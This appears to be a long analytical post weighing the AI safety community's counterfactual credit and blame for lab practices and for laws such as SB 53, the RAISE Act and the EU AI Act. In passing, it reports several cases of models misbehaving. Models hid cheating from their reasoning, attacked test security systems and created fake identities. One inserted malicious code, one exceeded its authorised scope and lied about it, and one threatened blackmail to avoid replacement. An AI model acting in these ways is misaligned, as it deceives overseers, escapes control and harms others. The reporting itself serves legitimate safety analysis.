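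Another commenter doubted that the world would pause until a problem was solved, because a problem can be clear enough for a company to put staff on it without being clear enough for governments and rival companies to agree on a pause. The commenter did accept the weaker argument that the more visible a problem is, the more the world will respond by spending more on it or slowing down, so an extra researcher matters less than one would think. On this view, most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do more good at an outside or government evaluator.

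Dai's readers had similar doubts. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release AI despite obvious faults, fixing an obvious fault makes the released system safer without bringing the release forward by much. That weakens Dai's case against legible work, but it also makes explaining obscure problems to leaders less valuable. Another reader objected that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The reader's main example was RLHF, presumably because a model trained to please raters may also learn to hide its mistakes from them.

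Insiders have sometimes had to push their companies to acknowledge the risk of extinction at all. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal advocacy. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't understand that AGI might be near, not from senior leadership. Those managers were protecting the company's reputation, so commercial pressure alone would probably have kept researchers quiet for longer.

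### How much worse could today's AI have been?

Marks says that the state of AI safety could be worse, though people talk as if it couldn't. He says today's models mostly refrain from harm, reason in readable text, and are of some use for tasks with no automatic check, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. They could instead have been good at making money and nearly useless for such work.

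He thinks all three advantages come largely from building AI out of language models, which makes it harder to credit the safety community with them. Google's researchers had their own reasons to develop language models, and companies let models reason in text because it improves the answers. Ngo replied that most of what has gone better than expected was luck. Marks agreed that there had been plenty of luck and that it was important to separate luck from useful safety work.

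The safety community has a better claim to have kept models' written reasoning readable. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. They advised labs not to train models this way. A company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to do so, since customers and reporters dislike reading a chatbot's plans to cheat. The benefit may not last, though. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its new model, GPT-6 Astra, better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

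Marks also defends a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. The plan works only if no generation takes over and each is useful and honest enough to help with its successor, so even a small reduction in a model's tendency to sabotage safety research is valuable. Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a model is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. Without that signal, anyone assigning credit can also count the safeguards a company has added but can't measure how much they reduced the chance of a takeover.

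### Training models on written principles

Safety researchers at the labs developed the best-known ways of training a model to follow written principles. DeepMind wrote rules for its chatbot Sparrow in 2022, and Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI" that December. In Anthropic's method, the model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. In a later step, AI ratings replace some of the human ratings.

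Other companies soon did something similar. OpenAI published a document describing how its models should behave in May 2024, and by December it was training some models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had used a constitutional approach in training its V3 model. DeepSeek has few ties to the safety community, but the method saves money because ratings from an AI are much cheaper than ratings from people. DeepSeek used it to judge answers to open-ended questions, which may have made V3 more useful without making it any safer.

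Without the safety community, companies would probably have borrowed their rules from social media. Ngo thinks they largely did so anyway, even setting up "Trust and Safety" teams. Some of OpenAI's earliest trust and safety work was meant to stop people from using GPT-2 to write pornography. Ngo considered three of the six kinds of harm listed in the introduction to an early Anthropic paper ideological, and another two common pretexts for censorship. The only one left was the leaking of personal information. Whether or not he is right about censorship, reporters notice all six, so a company with no fear of catastrophe would have written rules against them within a year or two of launching a popular chatbot.

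Without the safety community, firms might have written much the same rules for their AI, but they might not have trained it to follow them in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older Claude models to test how well training in good behaviour carries over to new situations. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but did not change the results of separate audits.

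A company that only wanted a good test score would have chosen the direct training, because it produces one. A purely commercial lab might have skipped, or at least put off, looking for training that also works beyond the test. Such training is still far from reliable. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### Safety frameworks with thresholds

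In a safety framework, a company states in advance which dangerous AI abilities would require it to add which safeguards, or to stop. The idea came from ARC Evals (later METR), which Anthropic credited when it published the first such framework in September 2023.

| Company | First framework | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
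| OpenAI | December 2023 | It had promised a policy before the British summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A second summit, in Seoul, was days away |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | They had accepted this deadline in Seoul |

Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, and only after governments had asked for one. Some American states now require such frameworks by law. But we can infer little from the delay about what Meta would have done without an example to copy. Google and Microsoft had published principles for responsible AI years earlier, mainly on issues such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Neither company seemed about to set a threshold for AI that could help build a biological weapon or copy itself onto other computers. Without the safety community, firms would probably have had a weaker substitute for this practice than for the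 other two examined here.

The frameworks spread easily partly because they require little of companies, which write their own thresholds and usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. In April 2025 OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

A capability threshold slowed OpenAI down in 2026. In August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.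 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

But the framework was only one cause of delay. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Any company whose software had broken into another firm would have wanted to tighten its security, if only to limit its legal liability. Anthropic also had a framework but insisted that its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.

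OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

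These figures don't measure what the delay achieved, because OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to research that had been going on for much longer. The company had also concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions, which is what the second test measures. Given the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, a perfect score may not carry over to situations that look different from the test.

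### Outside evaluation before release

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let ARC Evals test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Anthropic also gave the group access to Claude. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release.

Companies would have done some outside testing without the safety community. Software firms have long paid outside hackers to look for security holes. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, and found error rates of up to 35 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. The companies released better versions within months. But those products were already on sale, and the fault was easy to explain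 to the public. People outside the safety community seem much less likely to have asked to check an unreleased model for signs that it might escape human control.

Such tests now find real misbehaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Recording these actions makes the problem easier to see, but it lowers the risk only if the company then changes the model, restricts it or delays its release.

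### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

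There is a purely commercial explanation, because customers would have noticed that the agent exceeded its instructions and then lied about it, and nobody wants to pay for that. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public after a summer of embarrassing incidents. Earlier that month, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A reckless launch would therefore have looked especially bad.

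The timing makes the safety staff's contribution clearer. Before the flattery episode of 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and users in trials seemed to like the update. OpenAI learned how bad the problem was from the public. In 2026 it had tests for honesty and for staying within instructions, and it acted on the results before any customer had used the model. Without those tests, OpenAI would probably have launched in October and fixed the model after users complained. The exposure might have lasted only a few weeks, but the model's predecessor could already break into well-protected systems.

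It is less clear that shelving the model lowered the risk by much. OpenAI still had the model and turned to making future, more capable ones safer. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The public therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a better model.

At the start of September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, largely because it stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks later, the company rejected Astra's successor because it was worse at staying within scope. Evidently, a safety gain in one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next, which is a problem for Marks's plan to build each generation safely on the last. The plan also depends on noticing when a model gets worse, which OpenAI's researchers did this time.

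## Who deserves credit for government action on AI risk?

Three groups sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risk, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Encode Justice was a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. Economic Security California Action wanted to "hold Big Tech accountable", its director said in a California Senate press release. Only the first group clearly belongs to the safety community, so even an official list of sponsors doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

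### How to trace influence on a law

Political scientists often reconstruct the steps between a group's demand and a government's decision, a method called process tracing. A researcher finds out who drafted the text, who opposed it, whom the drafters consulted and what changed between drafts. It also helps to check whether similar governments acted without the same advocates.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove. A claim has to pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it. For example, a charity that says it got a clause into a law must have asked for the clause before it appeared. A "smoking gun" confirms a claim, but its absence doesn't refute it. An email in which an official pastes the charity's wording into the draft would count. A "straw in the wind" makes a claim only slightly more or less likely.

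Later researchers replaced these categories with probabilities. Suppose a charity that drafted a bill has a 90 percent chance of being its official sponsor, and a charity that didn't has a 30 percent chance. Learning that a charity was a sponsor then triples the odds that it drafted the bill, which raises a 50 percent chance to 75 percent. A 2019 addendum to Collier's article notes that rival explanations can be true at the same time. For example, proof that a union shaped a bill doesn't rule out that a safety charity shaped it too.

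*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) describes serious limits to the method. Private lobbying leaves few documents, so the record may not show a group's influence. Interviewees misremember, and they have motives to mislead, since lobbyists like to claim victories and officials like to deny that anyone influenced them. Campaigning is also an unreliable sign of influence, because a busy campaign may achieve nothing and a group that officials already fear may not need to campaign. A group that loses a fight over a clause may still have prevented something worse.

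### Britain's summit and testing institute

Britain set up a £100 million AI task force in April 2023, modelled on its Covid vaccine unit. At first the government talked mainly about building Britain's own AI capability and spreading the use of safe AI. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose job was to test the most powerful models for dangers. In November, at the end of the international summit at Bletchley Park, the task force became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

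The task force's change of purpose is better evidence of the safety community's influence than its creation. The extinction statement came out a month after the task force was created, so it can't explain why the government created it. In June the government made Ian Hogarth chair. He was an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Byline Times (2023) complained that Paul Christiano had also joined, and that his research group, which had ties to Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, was a partner for the summit. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, later became the institute's chief scientist.

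But the people with the most direct access to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak were running AI companies. New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting that May with Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks, and got each to agree to let his task force test models before release. Two people told TIME that he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

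The meeting was on 24 May, and the statement came out on 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have merged separate memories, the kind of error Dür warns about. Sunak's own recollections would also need checking, because he has taken a paid job advising Anthropic, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

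Britain had other reasons to act. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" in June, when they were dealing with both ChatGPT and the extinction statement. Sunak also had political aims. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, treats the summit as a big personal bet for Sunak and says it attracted the American vice president and the head of the European Commission, though voters were unlikely to notice.

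What other governments did suggests what might have happened without the advocates. Japan used its G7 presidency to start talks on generative AI in May 2023, and China issued rules for chatbots that July, mostly about content. International meetings about AI therefore seem likely to have happened anyway. But neither country set up a public body that year to test unreleased models for signs that they might escape control. Britain did, and the safety community probably deserves much of the credit for that.

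The United States founded a testing institute at the same time as Britain, but it is an imperfect comparison. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for a first group of AI policy fellows, and programme fellows went on to work in government departments and for congressional committees. Christiano later became head of safety at the American institute.

It isn't clear that the British institute reduced risk. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch, but TIME concluded that it hadn't yet shown that its tests could make AI safer. It asked the labs for their models' weights (the numbers that make up the network) and dropped the request when they refused. Irving said the science of testing wasn't strong enough to rule out all risks. The labs gave the institute access voluntarily, so it had to stay on good terms with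 the companies it was checking.

### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and to be able to shut a model down. The safety community supplied one of the bill's sponsors and some of the arguments for it, but the bill had much wider support. *SB 1047 was vetoed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes unions of actors, service workers and ironworkers, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and a parents' group. It also reports 77 percent support among California voters, which legislators could have known about without hearing from anyone worried about extinction.

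Labs with roots in the safety community disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for it to be weakened, got some of the changes it wanted, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 120 employees of frontier labs supported it. Counting each lab as part of the safety community would therefore give the community both credit for the bill and part of the blame for its defeat.

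Opposition was also broad. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which safety researchers use. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, answered objections from Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress and accused them of repeating industry talking points.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his main complaint, that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. This explanation looks doubtful, because a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to very large developers. He was probably more concerned about the burden on companies, which was much lighter under SB 53.

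| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in earlier drafts | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Main size limit | $100 million to train the model | $100 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Largest fine for a first offence | 10% of the cost of the computing | $10 million | $1 million |

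The largest fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. Lawmakers also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers. SB 53 still requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

The path from SB 1047 to SB 53 is unusually well documented. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group led by three senior academics and policy experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 adopted both. The report also stressed independent evaluation, but lawmakers still cut the audits. Without SB 1047 there would probably have been no working group, so the safety community's effort seems to have mattered even though that bill failed.

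The committee's analysis also drew on evidence from the safety community. To explain how humans might lose control of AI, the committee cited tests in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a puzzle meant to block bots, a model copied itself over its replacement, and Claude threatened blackmail to avoid being replaced. Safety researchers ran most of these tests, some of them inside the labs. The analysis also relied on the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at the British summit. These citations are only weak evidence of the community's influence, since legislators may vote for reasons unrelated to the sources a committee cites.

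The list of registered supporters of SB 53 has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. About 15 entries are recognisably safety organisations, at least ten are children's, parents' or youth groups, and three are unions. Some of these groups also mattered outside California. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, after child-safety campaigners, artists and state officials had objected to it. If the block had become law, SB 53 might have had very little effect.

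Anthropic supported SB 53 and said that the law's requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. If so, the law changed little at first, and its main benefit is to stop labs from abandoning those practices under competitive pressure. That benefit may be valuable, but it will be hard to observe. The first official summary of incident reports, due by January 2027, will count incidents but won't show whether the law prevented any disasters.

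Without the safety community, California would probably still have passed AI laws about children's use of chatbots, discrimination, and jobs. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. A law about models that evade their developers' control seems much less likely to have passed without that community.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated weaker terms before signing, and the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, the same as in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its main author in the Assembly, Alex Bores, has a computer science degree and worked in technology,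 so he could understand AI without a lobbyist's help. In late 2025 a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made defeating Bores its first project. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Illinois went further with SB 315, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The California bills had also included audits, until Newsom's veto and industry lobbying removed them. This is consistent with SB 1047 having a lasting influence, but the text of SB 315 can't show who added the audits. Drafts and letters from Springfield might show whether the idea came from a safety group, a legislator or the auditing profession.

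California, New York and Illinois did not act independently. New York and Illinois had California's bills to copy, and California's SB 53 drew on the EU's AI Act. Without SB 1047, the New York and Illinois laws might not exist, or might look very different. So the fact that several states acted doesn't show that the original advocates were replaceable.

### General-purpose AI in the European Union

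The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set rules according to how people used AI. It effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, asked from the start for the Act to cover them. In May 2022 France, which held the EU's rotating presidency, proposed doing so. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced this as French support for one of the institute's major positions.

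The institute's claim passes the hoop test because its request came first. ChatGPT can't be the explanation because it came out six months later. But no smoking-gun evidence confirms the institute's claim, and French officials may have reached the same conclusion by noticing that large models were becoming the basis for other products. At the end of 2022, national governments agreed that some rules should apply to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) explains.

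ChatGPT then changed the politics. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that its popularity surprised the EU's legislators. People outside the safety community also wanted the exemption removed. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports that researchers including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak published a brief against it, with 57 other signatories. Many of them cared more about bias and corporate power than about extinction, so after ChatGPT, legislators would almost certainly have included general-purpose models in the law even without the safety community's efforts.

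OpenAI lobbied in the opposite direction. In 2022 it repeatedly told officials that its general-purpose systems shouldn't count as "high risk", an argument Google and Microsoft also made, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Some of OpenAI's proposed wording ended up in the European Parliament's version of the law.

The most revealing change was by France, which proposed the rules in 2022 but tried to weaken them in late 2023, together with Germany and Italy. In between, the French company Mistral had started building large models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how Cédric O, a former French minister advising Mistral, helped to organise a letter from 150 companies warning that the law would hurt Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales".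 It also found that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and meetings measure access rather than influence, but France's reversal is hard to explain without Mistral.

The final law kept the rules but made them lighter. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, and developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Future of Life Institute (2023) had also asked for third-party assessment, which the law doesn't generally require for these models.

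Safety researchers had more influence over the July 2025 code of practice, which explains how companies can comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded. The safety chapter names loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. It also brings back some outside evaluation, with exceptions.

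OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Several signatories already had safety frameworks, so their signatures don't show how much their behaviour changed. From 2022 onwards, at least, the AI Act would probably have covered general-purpose models even without the particular people who pushed for it, but it seems less likely that it would have addressed loss of control without them.

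### Chip export controls

It isn't clear whether some policies that safety advocates supported reduced or increased risk. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Open Philanthropy had given $55 million in 2019 to start a research centre at Georgetown University, and the centre's staff wrote influential work on such controls. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of its researchers, Tarun Chhabra, were working on technology policy at the White House by 2021.

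The US government had strong reasons of its own to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Officials worried about China's military and wanted the United States to stay ahead. They had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the best chipmaking machines to China. Some restrictions would therefore probably have come even if nobody had feared losing control of AI, though perhaps later or with less focus on chips for training large models.

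Defenders argue that the controls slow Chinese labs and so give American labs more time to be careful. But American labs might use that time to go faster, and the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and to see AI as a contest. Amodei has argued for strict controls, which also handicap Anthropic's competitors. Without evidence about what American labs did with the extra time, or how China would have behaved otherwise, the controls shouldn't count as a gain or a loss in safety.

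### Britain's call for an international agreement

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he fears a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors.

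Burnham's immediate sources are known. The AI Security Institute had briefed him in a letter, and he asked it to publish the letter that day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. The week before, there had been a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, apparently carried out with AI's help.

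The cyberattack may explain why Burnham ordered a review of government defences, but not why he talked about AI building itself. The institute's letter and his conversations with the labs are much more likely sources of that concern. The institute survived Sunak's loss of office in 2024 and a change in British policy by 2025, which *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) calls a sharp turn. Without the institute, Burnham would have depended more on company executives for information. Any British leader with the G20 presidency might have put AI on the agenda in 2026, but perhaps with more emphasis on growth and less on control.

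So far Burnham has only made a proposal. The institute is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, which are still divided over chips and other issues. The labs whose leaders Burnham consulted are American or American-owned, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement missing either country would leave out much of frontier AI.

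## Are credit and blame being counted by the same rules?

Anyone who excuses founding a lab because others would have built one anyway should also ask whether others would have done its safety work. Critics say safety advocates often skip that question. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, one commenter argued that more capable AI may be the most likely path to safety, since classified research would continue even if commercial research stopped. Another replied that this conclusion can be reached only through "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people treat their bad effects as inevitable but assume their good ones would not have happened without them.

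One respondent called this ungenerous, because even a lab that stayed out of the commercial race would need frontier models to do useful safety work. That may be a good reason to accept some harm, but the harm should still be counted. In the first post of *What just happened?*, Ngo calls a related mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and then become a major force behind it.

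### One history, five totals

Suppose the safety community helped to found several labs and also developed safety methods. We can measure both effects in months available to prepare for dangerous AI. AI that arrives a month early subtracts a month, and safety work that saves people a month adds one. The figures here are invented.

| Who acts | Months gained through safety work | Months lost through faster AI |
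|---|---|---|
| The safety community alone | 14 | 24 |
| Everyone else alone | 10 | 28 |
| Both | 16 | 36 |

Removing the community reduces the gain from 16 months to 10 and the loss from 36 to 28, so its counterfactual impact is 6 months gained and 8 lost. A cruder rule counts what the community would have done if nobody else had existed, which is 14 months gained and 24 lost. With only two actors, the Shapley value is the average of the two results, which is 10 months gained and 16 lost.

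Suppose also that 4 of the community's 14 months of gains came from research outside the labs, and the other 10 from the labs' own safety teams and policies.

| How someone counts the community's effects | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact for both | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Shapley value for both | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| As if nobody else existed, for both | 14 | 24 | −10 |
| Flattering mix: gains as if nobody else existed, losses by counterfactual impact | 14 | 8 | +6 |
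| Hostile mix: gains from outside research only, all losses as if nobody else existed | 4 | 24 | −20 |

Applying any one rule to both columns gives a net harm, but the flattering mix of rules gives a net benefit of six months. Treating the losses as completely inevitable would give a benefit of 14 months.

The hostile mix is just as unfair, because the community gets blamed for everything the labs did but gets no credit for the labs' safety teams. A critic can reasonably leave the labs out, but only from both credit and blame. If outside researchers lost 3 months by publishing useful ideas, their total is 4 − 3, a gain of one month. This is consistent with the loss of 10 months in the table, which covers a larger group.

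A full accounting would include other ways safety work could do harm. Schmied lists several, including bad regulation, political polarisation and a false sense of security. One of his readers added that if AI turns out to be mostly beneficial, slowing it down also does harm.

### When harms really are easier to replace

Using one rule for both columns doesn't mean assuming that harms and benefits are equally replaceable. Suppose there was good evidence that everyone else alone would have gained only 5 months through safety work, not 10. The community's counterfactual gain would rise to 11 months, and its net impact would be +3 without any change of rule. (Its Shapley total would still be negative, at −3.5, so an honest accountant would report both.)

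Some real cases fit this pattern. Without ChatGPT, a company outside the safety community might well have had a hit chatbot within a year or so, but no such company seemed about to set a threshold for AI that could copy itself onto other computers. Other cases point the opposite way. Few people outside the community were ready to bet on giant language models in 2019, while any company would have fixed a chatbot that flattered its users. Defenders who mention only the first pair of cases, or critics who mention only the second, are choosing cases to fit their conclusion.

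Each claim of credit or blame therefore needs its own evidence about who would have acted instead, when, and whether they themselves depended on the community. Credit and blame also have to be judged against the same counterfactual. Someone who thinks OpenAI would have kept Anthropic's engineers if Anthropic had never existed should assume it would have kept many of the safety researchers too.

### Ngo's case against trusting the ledger

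Ngo doubts that people can fill in such a ledger honestly. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a researcher's work, so the researcher can nearly always imagine an alternative that makes the work look helpful. Money, prestige or the wish to matter then influences which alternative they choose. He compares these arguments to the reasoning of an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The plan depends on what other investors do, and meanwhile it makes the bubble bigger.

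He would rather judge people by their integrity and by whether their policy would still be good if many others adopted it. He thinks someone who reasoned this way would be less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys". As evidence of integrity, he looks for people who criticise the powerful when few around them do. He gives much less weight to charitable donations or veganism, since Sam Bankman-Fried showed that altruism and integrity differ. He wants the field to treat appeals to very uncertain counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person has shown enough integrity, for instance by blowing the whistle on an employer.

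A commenter whom Ngo calls Lukas objected that the size of the harm still matters. Most of the people Ngo criticises never denied that faster AI was bad. They thought other effects could outweigh it, so evidence that they sped AI up doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Ngo admitted he couldn't show that a clear-eyed count would come out negative. His evidence is about how people argue, such as his claim that the original version of Christiano's retrospective on RLHF didn't mention ChatGPT. That is a fair reason to discount Christiano's estimate, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

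Lukas also saw no good alternative to reasoning about counterfactuals. He preferred a community where people earnestly try to work out the effects of their actions, even if they sometimes rationalise, to one with norms so strict that they demand conformity and rule out good plans. Ngo answered that people in an unhealthy field should find another approach or "go sit on a beach somewhere". Lukas thought this would make things worse, because he believes the community's good work outweighs the bad by a good margin. Both this belief and the belief that leaving would be better are counterfactual estimates.

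People can rationalise their way around principles too. A commenter under Ngo's first post pointed out that people who value integrity disagree about what it requires. Some think honesty means never lying, and others think it means giving everyone an accurate impression of the important facts, so a person can pick whichever definition is convenient. Another commenter replied that once a community has agreed on its rules, they are hard to change. Someone who reasons only from consequences can more easily present a self-serving change of mind as a response to new evidence.

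Asking what would happen if many people followed a policy doesn't settle the argument either. One commenter didn't think the world would look any safer if everyone who worried about extinction had stayed away from building AI. Another noted that this reasoning uses Ngo's own principle but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Integrity is a useful test of whose estimates to trust, especially when only insiders have the facts. It can't replace the estimates, because we can't infer how much someone speeds up AI from how honest they are.

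### Worse than doing nothing, or worse than the best plan?

Ngo uses "pessimizing" to mean any push away from one's goal, not just the worst possible result. But measuring a push requires a baseline, and a commenter argued that the natural baseline is what would have happened if the group had done nothing. Otherwise, one could accuse effective altruists of pessimizing animal welfare just because some of them chose to work on the long-term future instead.

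The two baselines can lead to very different judgements. Suppose the community's counterfactual impact was 12 months gained and 8 lost, and by staying out of the labs it could have gained the same 12 and lost only 1. Its net impact was a gain of 4 months, which is 7 fewer than it could have achieved. It would be misleading to say the community "pessimised", though "wasted an opportunity" might be fair.

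A commenter called Tom thought something like this had plausibly happened. He also suspected that the community's aim had drifted from advancing alignment towards putting its own members in power. But he judged the community by how well people can align AI at each level of capability, which leaves out when AI reaches that level. A community could do well by this measure and still have brought dangerous AI forward by years.

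Even the better plan might not have worked. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* lists six political battles involving OpenAI and counts only two as wins for safety advocates: Musk's departure and the defeat of the plan to make the company fully for-profit. People who lost most of their fights inside one lab might not have been able to slow down several. Another commenter suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, the disappointing results don't prove that anyone overlooked a better strategy.

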